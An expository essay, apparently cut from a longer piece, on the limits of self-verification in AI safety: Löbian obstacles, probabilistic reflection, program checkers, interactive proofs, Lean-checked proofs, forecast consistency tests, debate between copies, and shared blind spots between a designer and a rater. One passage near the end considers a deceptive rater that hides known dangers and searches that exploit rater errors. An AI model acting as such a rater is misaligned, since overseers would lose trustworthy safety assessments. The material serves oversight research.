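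- The successor will act only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
- Whatever T proves to be safe is safe.
- Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first claim by reading the successor's code. The second claim is a reflection principle for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this second claim, T would also prove that every action is safe, including pouring nitric acid into a drum of solvent. A sensible T can't prove that, so the agent can't approve the successor, even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

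*Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a reply in an online discussion of this research, describes requiring a safety proof for every modification as the starting point for work on the problem, not a solution. An agent with this requirement will usually be unable to approve any successor that bases its own decisions on proofs in the same theory. The difficulty is therefore broader than some safe modifications happening to have no proof.

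One way around the problem is to have each theory prove only the soundness of a weaker one. T₁ is a starting theory T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves to be safe is safe. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ includes the axiom that whatever T₂ proves to be safe is safe.

The cost is that every successor has a weaker theory than the agent that approved it. If the institute starts with T₃₆₅ and the agent replaces itself once a day, after a year it will be using T₀ and won't be able to approve anyone. Yudkowsky calls this stepping down undesirable in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Logicians can extend the ladder beyond all the finite levels, so that nobody has to fix the number of successors in advance, but every way down still ends after finitely many steps. (A later section looks at chains of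 supervisors that aren't formal theories.)

Giving agents more trust in their successors can also backfire. Suppose an agent must empty a waste tank at some point, but may put this off if it can prove that its successor will make sure the tank gets emptied. If each agent fully trusts its successor's proofs, each can reason that the next agent will either empty the tank or have proved that a later one will. Every agent then puts it off, and the tank is never emptied. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

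The obstacle's practical importance is debatable. An agent with the rule "do what T proves to be safe" already acts on T's proofs without having proved that T is sound. Its designers could explicitly permit it to install successors with the same theory and rule. They would then rely on their own reasons for trusting T, such as a long record of use and a clear idea of what the axioms mean. This seems acceptable for a laboratory scheduler, but it gives up the original aim of having the agent prove that each step is safe.

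### Reflection with probabilities

Gödel's theorem concerns certainty, but a predictor returns only probabilities. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have studied whether using probabilities makes it possible for a system to trust itself.

Alfred Tarski proved a related result in the 1930s. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't define truth for its own language, because it would then contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) introduced work in which Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász started from Tarski's result and showed that a language can nevertheless contain a name for its own probability function.

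Call the function Pr. Ideally, Pr would describe its own values exactly, giving probability 1 to a claim that a sentence's probability lies between two numbers a and b if and only if the claim is true. This is impossible. Let G be the sentence "Pr(G) is less than 1". If G is true, Pr(G) has to be 1, which makes G false. If G is false, Pr(G) is 1, so G has to be true.

Christiano and his co-authors kept only half of the requirement. If Pr gives a sentence φ a probability strictly between a and b, then Pr is certain of that:

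a < Pr(φ) < b ⇒ Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1

Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." It is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%. In the probabilistic version, the function Pr assigns the sentence a probability of exactly 0.3, but it can't assign certainty to the claim that this probability is exactly 0.3. It assigns certainty only to the claim that the probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, with a 30% chance that it is slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it isn't. The sentence is true only if its probability is below 0.3, so the 30% chance of that matches the 0.3 assigned to the sentence.

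According to *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, the paper concludes that Tarski's limit is "in some sense an artifact of the infinite precision" that complete certainty requires. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable probability function Pr exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that the result didn't yet remove the Löbian obstacle.

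Pr also can't assign probability 1 to the claim that the reflection rule holds for all sentences, because according to the walkthrough, this leads to a contradiction. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, proves the stronger result that Pr must assign probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and also satisfies a general reflection rule stated in its own language. It can still assign probability 1 to its coherence alone. So Pr can satisfy a rule while assigning probability 0 to the general claim that it does.

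Even where reflection works, it guarantees only that Pr is accurate about its own probabilities. Suppose Pr gives the acid reaction a probability of 0.001. Reflection ensures that Pr assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between 0.0009 and 0.0011. That statement is correct, but it doesn't show whether the reaction is really that unlikely.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. It improves these probabilities as a separate process proves more theorems. A computer could run the algorithm, but it is far too slow for practical use.

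The idea comes from a stock market in which each statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Suppose the price of "this digit of pi is a 7" stays at 20 cents for one distant digit after another. About a tenth of these statements are true, so a trader who keeps selling the shares will make an average of about 10 cents on each. The logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits this way. Prices that satisfy it must eventually be free of any pattern of mistakes that an efficient trader could exploit.

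Some of these patterns concern the algorithm itself. If the market systematically mispriced statements about its own prices, a trader could profit from that too. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that the algorithm learns accurate beliefs about its current beliefs. As with probabilistic reflection, small errors remain, and they prevent the usual paradoxes.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, also covers trust in future beliefs. Suppose the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 0.5 today and expects tomorrow's probability to be 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Today's probability matches the average of tomorrow's, but the algorithm could still treat a high probability tomorrow as evidence that the statement is false. Self-trust rules this out. Roughly, if the algorithm supposes that tomorrow's probability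 will be above 0.9, it should now give the statement a probability of at least about 0.9. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this kind of trust, because the algorithm isn't proving that its future beliefs will be right.

The algorithm also learns to treat the process that supplies its theorems as reliable, but only up to finite proof lengths. It can learn to assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that the axioms lead to no contradiction within the first million lines of proof, and later to the same claim about a billion lines. Axioms whose first contradiction takes far longer to reach would receive similarly high probabilities for a very long time.

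These are impressive results, but they describe what happens eventually, with no practical deadline. They are also about logical facts, so for the Scientist AI they apply mainly to the computation gap between Q and P_n and don't supply missing facts about chemistry. If the institute's engineers gave a logical inductor the axiom "mixing two approved wastes never produces gas", then even if the axiom were false, the inductor would learn to predict its consequences very well and would trust its future self to predict them even better.

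More recent work applies expected values to the problem of successors. According to the research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an agent's errors about what its future self will choose are added to the final comparison without being multiplied. If the agent misjudges the value of its future choices by at most 2 points out of 100, no self-modification should look more than 2 points better than leaving itself alone. The notes add that this doesn't guarantee success, because the error must shrink as the agent learns and the limit must hold for every modification it could make. The agent can tolerate some uncertainty about its successor, but it calculates the points using its own scale of value and its own picture of the world.

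### Rice's theorem

The committee might prefer to inspect the agent's program instead of asking anyone about it. Rice's theorem limits what a fully general inspection tool could do. If some programs have a particular behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

Suppose somebody sells the institute a checker that always answers correctly whether a program will ever order the robots to mix acid with solvent. An engineer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, orders the mixture if the answer is "safe", and does nothing if the answer is "unsafe". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker can't work for every program.

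People can still verify particular programs. If a scheduler's only memory is 20 on/off switches, it has about a million possible states, and a computer can check all of them. A tool that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it answers "safe", though it won't approve some safe programs. Engineers can write programs that are simple enough for it to approve. They can also put a small piece of code between the agent and the robots to refuse every order to combine containers. As long as the robots take orders only through that code, they won't combine any waste on the agent's instructions, however complicated the agent is.

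For a predictor with fixed settings and a limit on the length of its inputs, the main practical obstacle is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. A computer could in principle try every input, but a predictor that accepts 1,000 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible inputs. Researchers would need a mathematical argument that covers huge numbers of inputs at once, or a sample of tests and some tolerance for error.

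Verification also depends on which property the engineers choose to prove. They could prove that the agent never combines containers with incompatible labels. But if the list of incompatible labels omits the pairing of nitric acid with organic solvents, a correct proof won't stop the agent from mixing them and bursting the container.

### What applies to the predictor

The point about self-proofs applies most directly to the predictor. The predictor's 0.97 is weak evidence for the same reason a self-proof is, and that reason doesn't depend on any detail of formal arithmetic.

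The theorems' more dramatic consequences don't apply as easily to predictors. One contradiction ruins a formal theory because every statement follows from it. If a predictor's probabilities for "gas" and "no gas" add up to 1.02, the error is small and the predictor may still be very useful. A predictor's answer that it is reliable doesn't show that it is broken, since many good predictors would give the same answer.

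Löb's theorem implies that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove that all its theorems are true, even if they are. The results about probability show that a coherent predictor, by contrast, normally expects its own probabilities to be accurate, whether or not they are. The committee therefore can't judge a system's reliability from the lack of such a proof or from the predictor's confidence in itself.

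A simple test can expose an unreliable predictor. No theorem rules this out in the way that Gödel's theorem rules out using a weaker part of a theory to prove the whole theory consistent. The chemist knows far less than the predictor about most things, but she can still show by experiment that its forecast was wrong.

The committee would need 30,000 laboratory-years to check its limit of 1 in 10,000. This number comes from the sample size needed to check such a low limit and doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

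### Popular appeals to Gödel

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about what a particular formal system can prove. Any statement that one system can't prove can be proved in another, if only by adding it as an axiom, though adding it doesn't give us a reason to believe it. The theorems therefore don't support the common argument that nobody can ever prove an AI system safe because some truths can't be proved. For example, they don't rule out a proof that a particular program never sends a particular order.

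According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that attempts to use Gödel's theorem to prove that minds aren't machines have failed. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made such an attempt in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later made similar claims. On this view, people can see truths that no machine can prove, and so will always be able to catch a machine's mistakes. Raatikainen observes in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that people put the idea forward again and again. For each suitable system, Gödel's method produces a sentence that is true but unprovable if the system is consistent. To know that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and people often can't tell, as Church couldn't with a system he had designed himself. The institute's chemist has an advantage over the predictor because she can run an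 experiment, but a robot could run one too.

Mathematicians trust arithmetic because they have a fairly clear idea of what its axioms are about, because Gentzen proved its consistency from a different principle, and because long use could have exposed a contradiction but hasn't. Some people defend a predictor that vouches for itself by arguing that even mathematics rests on faith in itself, but mathematicians don't rely on arithmetic to prove its own consistency. A new predictor could earn similar support, but the institute's engineers would have to gather the evidence.

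## Self-checks that do carry information

Some of that evidence can come from the predictor's own answers. A student who has solved an equation for x can put the result back into the equation and see whether the two sides match. This check is informative even though the result is the student's own, because a wrong result would almost always fail and the check uses only arithmetic that everybody already trusts. The engineers' spreadsheet had neither advantage. Repeating a calculation unchanged isn't a good check either. It can reveal an intermittent hardware fault, but a mistake in the method will produce the same wrong answer twice.

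So a self-check has some value if a faulty system would probably fail it and something simpler than the system judges the result. Computer scientists have worked out the limits of such checks.

### Checking one answer at a time

In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan looked for a way to check programs without proving them correct. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but often people only need to know whether the answer in front of them is right. Blum and Kannan proposed writing a small checker that runs the program on the input in question and also on related inputs. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* gives two conditions for a checker:

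- If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts its answer with probability at least 2/3.
- If the program's answer on this input is wrong, the checker accepts it with probability below 1/3.

Repeating the check and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of mistake as rare as you like.

Suppose two contractors have drawn the institute's gas pipes and numbered the junctions differently, and the engineers want to know whether both diagrams show the same network. No known method answers this efficiently for all diagrams. A program answers that the networks are different. To test this answer, a checker secretly picks one diagram by coin toss, renumbers its junctions at random, and asks the program which original it came from. If the networks are different, a correct program will always pick the right one. If they are the same, the renumbered diagram could equally well have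 come from either original, so the program can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

If the program instead answers that the networks are the same, the checker can use further queries to find out which junction corresponds to which, then compare the diagrams pipe by pipe. The checker doesn't need to know how to solve the problem itself in either case. But a pass covers only this pair of diagrams. The program could be wrong about other pairs, and if it is, the checker may even reject a correct answer about this one.

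### The Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld designed a test for a program's answers as a whole. In the simplest version of the test, the program takes a string of bits and returns one bit. Addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0, and works position by position on strings. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y. Every such function adds up the bits in certain fixed positions.

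Suppose the correct function for three-bit strings adds the first and third bits modulo 2. It returns 1 for 110, 1 for 011 and 0 for 101. These answers are consistent because 110 + 011 = 101 and 1 + 1 = 0. If a faulty program returned 1 for 101 but got the other two right, the tester could see the inconsistency without knowing any of the correct answers.

Each round of the test picks x and y at random, asks for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and rejects the program if f(x) + f(y) doesn't equal f(x + y). Suppose the program differs from every linear function on at least a share δ of inputs. In a 2016 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Dana Moshkovitz proves that each round then rejects with probability at least δ/2 or 2/9, whichever is smaller. If δ is 10%, each round has at least a 5% chance of rejecting the program, so 60 rounds have a more than 95% chance of catching it. No test can work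 with only two queries per round, because some functions are far from linear, yet for any two inputs there is a linear function that matches them on both.

The proof treats the program's other answers as votes. If f were linear, f(x) would equal f(y) + f(x + y) for every y, so each y provides a vote on the value at x. Let g(x) be the value with the most votes.

1. If f(x) differs from g(x), at least half the votes go against f(x), and a round that tests this x rejects with probability at least 1/2. The overall rejection rate is therefore at least half the share of inputs on which f and g differ.
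2. Now suppose the rejection rate is below 2/9. Two random votes on the same x agree whenever two particular rounds of the test would both pass, which has a probability of more than 1 − 2/9 − 2/9 = 5/9. If a share P of the votes goes to the winner, two votes agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². This is above 5/9 only if P is above 2/3.
3. Take any x and y and choose z at random. The votes that use z are each wrong with probability below 1/3 for g(x), for g(y) and for g(x + y), so for some z all three are right. For that z, g(x) + g(y) = f(z) + f(x + z) + f(z) + f(y + z). The two copies of f(z) cancel, which leaves f(x + z) + f(y + z) = g(x + y). So g is linear.

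A program that is rarely rejected must therefore agree with some linear function on most inputs, though not necessarily the right one. A program that mistakenly adds the first and second bits instead of the first and third will pass every round and be wrong on half of all strings. A program that always returns 0 also passes. Because the right linear function and a wrong one both always pass, the test's likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1.

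A tester needs a fact from outside the program to rule out the wrong functions. For three-bit strings, the correct answers for 100, 010 and 001 are enough, because they show which positions to add. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a neater solution for programs that calculate remainders. Raising the number by one raises the remainder by one, unless the remainder goes back to zero. For example, 17 divided by 5 leaves 2, and 18 divided by 5 leaves 3. A program that always returns 0 passes the linear test but fails this "neighbor" test. Somebody who understood remainders had to write that rule, because the program's answers alone couldn't reveal it.

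Once a program has passed, people can use it to correct its own mistakes. Suppose it agrees with the right linear function on 90% of strings but is always wrong about the string 101. A user can pick a random string r, run the program on r and 101 + r, and add the outputs. Each input is a random string, so both outputs are right with a probability of at least 80%. Repeating this with different r and taking the most common sum gives the right answer for 101 with high probability.

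This method can't recover the danger of mixing nitric acid and acetone, because no equation connects that danger to the predictor's answers about randomly chosen mixtures. The test also assumes that the program is a fixed function, and a program that remembered earlier queries could adjust its later answers to fit. The Scientist AI's lack of memory should prevent this. *Interactive proofs* describes another safeguard, which is to put the question to a second copy that hasn't seen the earlier queries and accept only if the answers match.

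### Provers much stronger than their checkers

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described a more general arrangement, the interactive proof, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. Some prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability, but no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a low probability of convincing it of a false one.

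*Interactive proofs* gives the example of Marla, who tells Arthur that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Marla turns her back while Arthur pours each drink into an unmarked cup and decides at random which goes on the left. She then tastes both and says which is which. If she is guessing, her chance of being right 50 times in a row is less than one in a quadrillion. The test works even if Arthur can't taste the difference himself, but his choices must be random. The chapter proves that without randomness, a conversation can't establish more than a written proof could.

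The same idea works for counting problems that are far too large for the verifier to count directly. Suppose the institute's chemical store has two vents and is safe if at least one is open. Three of the four settings are then safe, but a program gives the count as four. Let a be 1 if the first vent is open and 0 if it is shut, and let b be the same for the second. The formula a + b − ab then equals 1 for the safe settings and 0 for the unsafe one.

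1. The verifier asks for a formula in a that gives the total over both settings of b. The correct one is a + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support its claim of four, the program has to send something else, such as 2a + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 5. No vent has a setting of 5, but the formulas still have values there. The program's formula gives 11, while the correct total is 6, so the program now has to support 11.
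3. It sends a formula in b whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, such as b + 5. The verifier picks b = 3, for which this gives 8. It then puts a = 5 and b = 3 into the original formula, gets 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, and rejects the claim.

Each false formula leads to another false claim, until the verifier reaches one it can check with a single calculation. The program escapes detection only if a false formula gives the same value as the correct one at the number the verifier picks at random, and two different straight lines cross at most once. If the verifier picks from 1,000 numbers, the chance of escape is about 1 in 500. Real versions calculate modulo a large prime, which makes the chance far smaller. With 40 vents there would be about a trillion settings, but the verifier would need only 40 short rounds.

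In 1990, an extension of this method showed that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long. In principle, a committee could therefore check the results of a system far more capable than itself. But the verifier must already have the formula that defines which settings are safe. If the formula leaves out a third vent, the program can prove a wrong total.

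### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

Proof assistants, software that checks mathematical proofs written as code, are the most successful use of this division of labour so far. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 human work-years. In 2026 an AI system from Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

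On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's AI system Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, and within a day Lean's users had certified it as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what they checked:

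- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the vetted statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked all 175,187 files himself. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations behind them. He is also writing an explanation for human readers, but his 265-page draft of November 22 still rests on 13 hypotheses it doesn't prove. Mathematicians therefore knew the proof was correct before they could follow it.

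Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that found the proof. This possible circularity does little harm here because the checking programs accepted the proof and Claude only started them. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that anyone can run them without Claude.

The checkers themselves could have faults. Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let it accept a false proof, which is one reason to use several checkers. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they never accept a false proof. That formal proof relies on set theory, so it doesn't require the checkers' logic to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

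None of this guarantees that a formal statement means what its readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false even though it compiles.

That mistake would be harmless because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is worse. If somebody accidentally left the list of incompatible wastes empty, a proof that the robots never mix incompatible wastes would be short and correct, but useless because it would hold whatever the robots mixed.

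*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so people had settled the statement before Claude reached it. Other results are less secure. Xena found that for around 38 of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. The formal statement of another famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. Nobody Xena had met claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and the best evidence that the statement is right is that a system built by the company Axiom could prove it. The proof is some evidence, since most wrong definitions would make the theorem false, but it is weak evidence against mistakes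 that make the theorem too easy to prove.

### Models that prove their answers

Developers can also train a model to return a proof with each answer. Suppose it answers that the largest number dividing both 252 and 198 is 18, and adds that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. A verifier who knows nothing about the model can check this answer by confirming that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so it can't be larger than 18.

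Amit and colleagues proposed "self-proving models" of this kind. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people specify a fixed verifier by hand, and it checks each answer as the model produces it. A proof applies to the specific answer you need, whereas test scores commonly give only an average, and a model that is right 99% of the time could still be wrong about that answer.

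For most laboratory questions, nobody knows how to write such a verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores training the verifier as well, which could cover tasks that are hard to describe in rules, but the committee then needs evidence about a second trained model. If a person does the checking, repetition may not help as much as the theory predicts. Suppose a verifier catches a false claim half the time in each round. If the rounds are independent, the claim survives ten of them about once in 1,000 tries. But if there is a 5% chance that the person has misunderstood the topic and would accept the claim every time, its chance of surviving never falls below 5%.

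*Neural Interactive Proofs* also mentions two kinds of certificate that could be useful for the Scientist AI. A "proof of inference" shows that a given model produced a given output. It could establish that the predictor returned 0.97 and that nobody altered the number, but not that 0.97 is accurate. A "proof of learning" shows that developers trained a model on certain data with certain settings. A committee that wants to rely on the safety theorem could use it to confirm that the training code it inspected produced the predictor.

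### Consistency tests on forecasts

A forecast of an accident has no proof that Lean could check. But a few lines of code can test whether a predictor's probabilities are coherent:

- Negation: the probabilities of "gas will form" and "gas won't form" add up to 1.
- Paraphrase: two questions with the same meaning get the same probability.
- Conditional: the probability that the robots combine the containers and gas forms equals the probability that they combine them, multiplied by the probability of gas if they do.

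These tests need no outcomes, so the engineers can run thousands in an afternoon. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. Suppose the predictor gives gas a probability of 0.10 and no gas a probability of 0.80. The second answer implies 0.20 for gas, which contradicts the first, and a trader could profit from the difference.

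The trader may move a price and earns any improvement in the forecast's logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. The two prices correspond to odds of gas forming of 1 to 9 and 1 to 4. If the trader moves both to 1 to 6, a probability of 1/7, the profit is about 0.02 whether or not gas forms. If the predictor had given "no gas" a probability of 0.50, the odds would be 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, the trader would move both to 1 to 3, and the guaranteed profit would be about 0.22. If it had given "gas" 0.10 and "no gas" 0.90, the guaranteed profit would be zero.

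If the Scientist AI failed such a check, the engineers would learn something about the computation gap. The ideal posterior P_n obeys the laws of probability exactly. If the predictor answers 0.10 and 0.80 for two probabilities that should sum to 1, the total is 0.10 too low, so at least one answer must differ from P_n by 0.05 or more. Engineers who had assumed a margin of 0.04 for these questions would then know it was too small, without having to ask the predictor how accurate it is.

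Consistency tests can also find knowledge that the network has but didn't use. Suppose it gives these answers:

- Nitric acid is a strong oxidizer: 0.99.
- Every strong oxidizer reacts dangerously with the institute's waste solvents: 0.95.
- Nitric acid reacts dangerously with the institute's waste solvents: 0.001.

The first two statements together imply the third, so the third must have a probability of at least 0.99 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.94. The predictor's answers are inconsistent, and an engineer who knows some logic but no chemistry can tell that one of them is badly wrong. Asking more questions gives a faulty predictor more chances to be inconsistent.

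But if the chemistry is missing from the world model altogether, the predictor will probably give the general rule a low probability too, and nothing will conflict. Suppose it is equally likely that the robots will or won't combine the containers tonight, and that gas can form only if they do:

| Statement | Predictor | Real process |
|---|---|---|
| The robots combine the containers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
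| Gas forms, if they combine them | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| They combine them and gas forms | 0.0005 | 0.45 |
| Gas forms | 0.0005 | 0.45 |
| No gas forms | 0.9995 | 0.55 |

Both columns pass, because in each the last two numbers add up to 1 and multiplying the first two gives the third. The predictor's probability of gas is 900 times too low, but no trader could make a guaranteed profit from it. The laws of probability restrict how answers fit together, so you could replace 0.001 with any other probability and adjust the rest to match. The linear function that adds the wrong bits has the same problem.

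Passing can also become less informative over time. If developers train a predictor until it passes, or add code that replaces 0.10 and 0.80 with 1/7 and 6/7, predictors with large errors will pass too. Developers would do better to keep some kinds of consistency test out of training and use them only for checking.

### Debate between copies

Debate is an attempt to extend self-checking to questions that have no formal statement. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors.

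Suppose one copy defends the waste rule with an argument of 1,024 steps, which is more than the committee can follow. The other copy picks the half that contains a mistake, then the faulty half of that half, and so on. After ten choices, one step remains, and the committee has to check only that step. As in the example with the vents, the defender of a false claim has to make further false claims until one is simple enough to check.

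This assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack. The assumption seems reasonable when a mistake is easy to point out once found, but finding it can be hard. The critic might have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong without knowing which of the 1,024 steps fails. It could then only guess which step to challenge, and the committee would find nothing wrong with 1,023 of them. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

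*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes using "doubly-efficient" interactive proofs instead. Ordinary interactive proofs limit only the verifier's work and may require an honest prover to do an impossible amount of computing. Doubly-efficient ones keep the honest prover's work manageable too. They also don't need a capable critic, because the limit on the chance of accepting a false claim holds against every possible prover, even one with unlimited computing power. (A weaker version, called an interactive argument, gives this protection only against provers with realistic computing power.)

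I think this is clearly better than debate for questions that people can state formally, such as whether a long calculation followed its rules. But "is this waste rule safe?" can't be stated formally until somebody has written down what counts as safe and what happens when the wastes mix. Debate can at least begin before anyone has done so, which is its main attraction for the institute.

Two copies of the same model can still provide a useful check. *Interactive proofs* explains that multiple provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, as long as they can't communicate during questioning. The verifier can then catch contradictions, much as police do when they question two suspects in separate rooms. The guarantees of these proofs are about formal statements, though, and two copies that both lack the acid reaction can give matching answers about the waste rule.

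Debate might still help if the network has learned something about the reaction, since a copy that wins by finding hazards may raise chemistry that did not come up when the network was asked about saving waste. The institute could measure this by holding debates about rules that its chemists have already tested. Suppose the copy defending the rule wins 95 of 100 debates about safe rules and 30 of 100 about dangerous ones. A win for the waste rule would then have a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in favour of safety, provided that any danger in the rule resembles those in the test set.

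## Shared blind spots when one model designs an agent and rates its safety

Debate can't expose the danger in the waste rule if the network has never learned how nitric acid reacts with organic solvents. In that case, the same gap in knowledge causes both the dangerous rule and the agent's low predicted risk. This is a common-mode blind spot, a gap in one model that causes both a design flaw and the failure to notice it.

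An unsafe agent can also get a good rating because the rater is deceptive, or because a search has found the rater's mistakes. A deceptive rater has learned about the reaction but gives a false answer because this serves some goal. A search that picks the design with the lowest predicted harm favours designs that the rater misjudges. The rater may be quite good at chemistry and still misjudge a design with one oddly worded rule. A blind spot requires neither a hidden goal nor a search, so even the first design can have one.

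The engineers can get some idea of which problem they have by varying the case. If a search has found a quirk in the rater, rewording the rule or replacing one solvent with another will probably bring the predicted harm back up. If the reaction is missing from the world model, the predicted harm will stay low for every rule that mixes these wastes. A deceptive rater might keep it low too, but the network's internal calculations would still represent the reaction, and researchers might be able to find it there.

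### How much a shared gap costs

Suppose 10% of agent designs are flawed, and the rater passes every sound design and, for whatever reason, 5% of the flawed ones. Then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of all designs are flawed and pass. The sound 90% also pass, so the chance that a passed design is flawed is 0.5/90.5, or about 0.55%.

Now suppose that half of the flaws come from a gap that the rater shares, and that it always misses these. Designs with these flaws make up 5% of the total. The rater still misses 5% of the other flaws, which adds 0.25%. In total, 5.25% of designs are flawed and pass, so the chance that a passed design is flawed is 5.25/95.25, or about 5.5%. A pass multiplies the odds that a design is sound by 20 if the errors are independent, but only by about 1.9 if half the flaws come from the shared gap.

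| Check | Designs that are flawed and pass | Chance that a passed design is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| A rater with independent errors | 0.5% | 0.55% |
| A rater that shares half the flaws' cause | 5.25% | 5.5% |
| The same rater, missing 1% of the other flaws instead of 5% | 5.05% | 5.3% |
| The same rater at 5%, plus a chemist who independently misses half of all flaws | 2.6% | 2.8% |

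Making the rater five times better at catching the flaws it can already detect hardly changes how many flawed designs get through. Adding a fairly bad inspector halves that number, as long as her misses are independent of the rater's.

The engineers could easily overlook the problem if they tested the rater on textbook flaws. It might miss 5% of those, which looks fine. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests a better measurement for software that AI systems write, defend and test. It is the rater's miss rate on the designer's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In this example the rater misses 52.5% of the designer's flaws and 5% of the others, so the ratio is 10.5.

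Calculating this ratio requires knowing which of the designer's designs are flawed. If the engineers let the predictor decide, it will label every design with the acid problem as sound. The sample will then contain only ordinary flaws, the rater will miss 5% of them, and the ratio will come out as a perfect 1.

### Pumps, programs and common causes

Engineers have long dealt with common causes of failure. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each of which fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together once in a million times. But a flood or a bad batch of seals could stop both. The beta-factor model attributes a fixed fraction of each pump's failures to such shared causes. If that fraction is 10%, both pumps fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times the independent rate. The rater example works similarly, with a fraction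 of one half.

Adding a second pump improves reliability because pumps often wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this reasoning doesn't automatically apply to software, where failures come from design faults. Two copies of a program have all the same bugs. N-version programming tries to avoid this problem by having separate teams write the program from the same specification, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes rules for isolating the teams to make their work as independent as possible.

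Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programs written this way really do fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, describe the design in detail:

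- Everyone worked from the same specification, in the programming language Pascal, without communicating with the other programmers.
- A version entered the experiment only if it passed 200 random tests.
- Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and counted a failure if any of 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.
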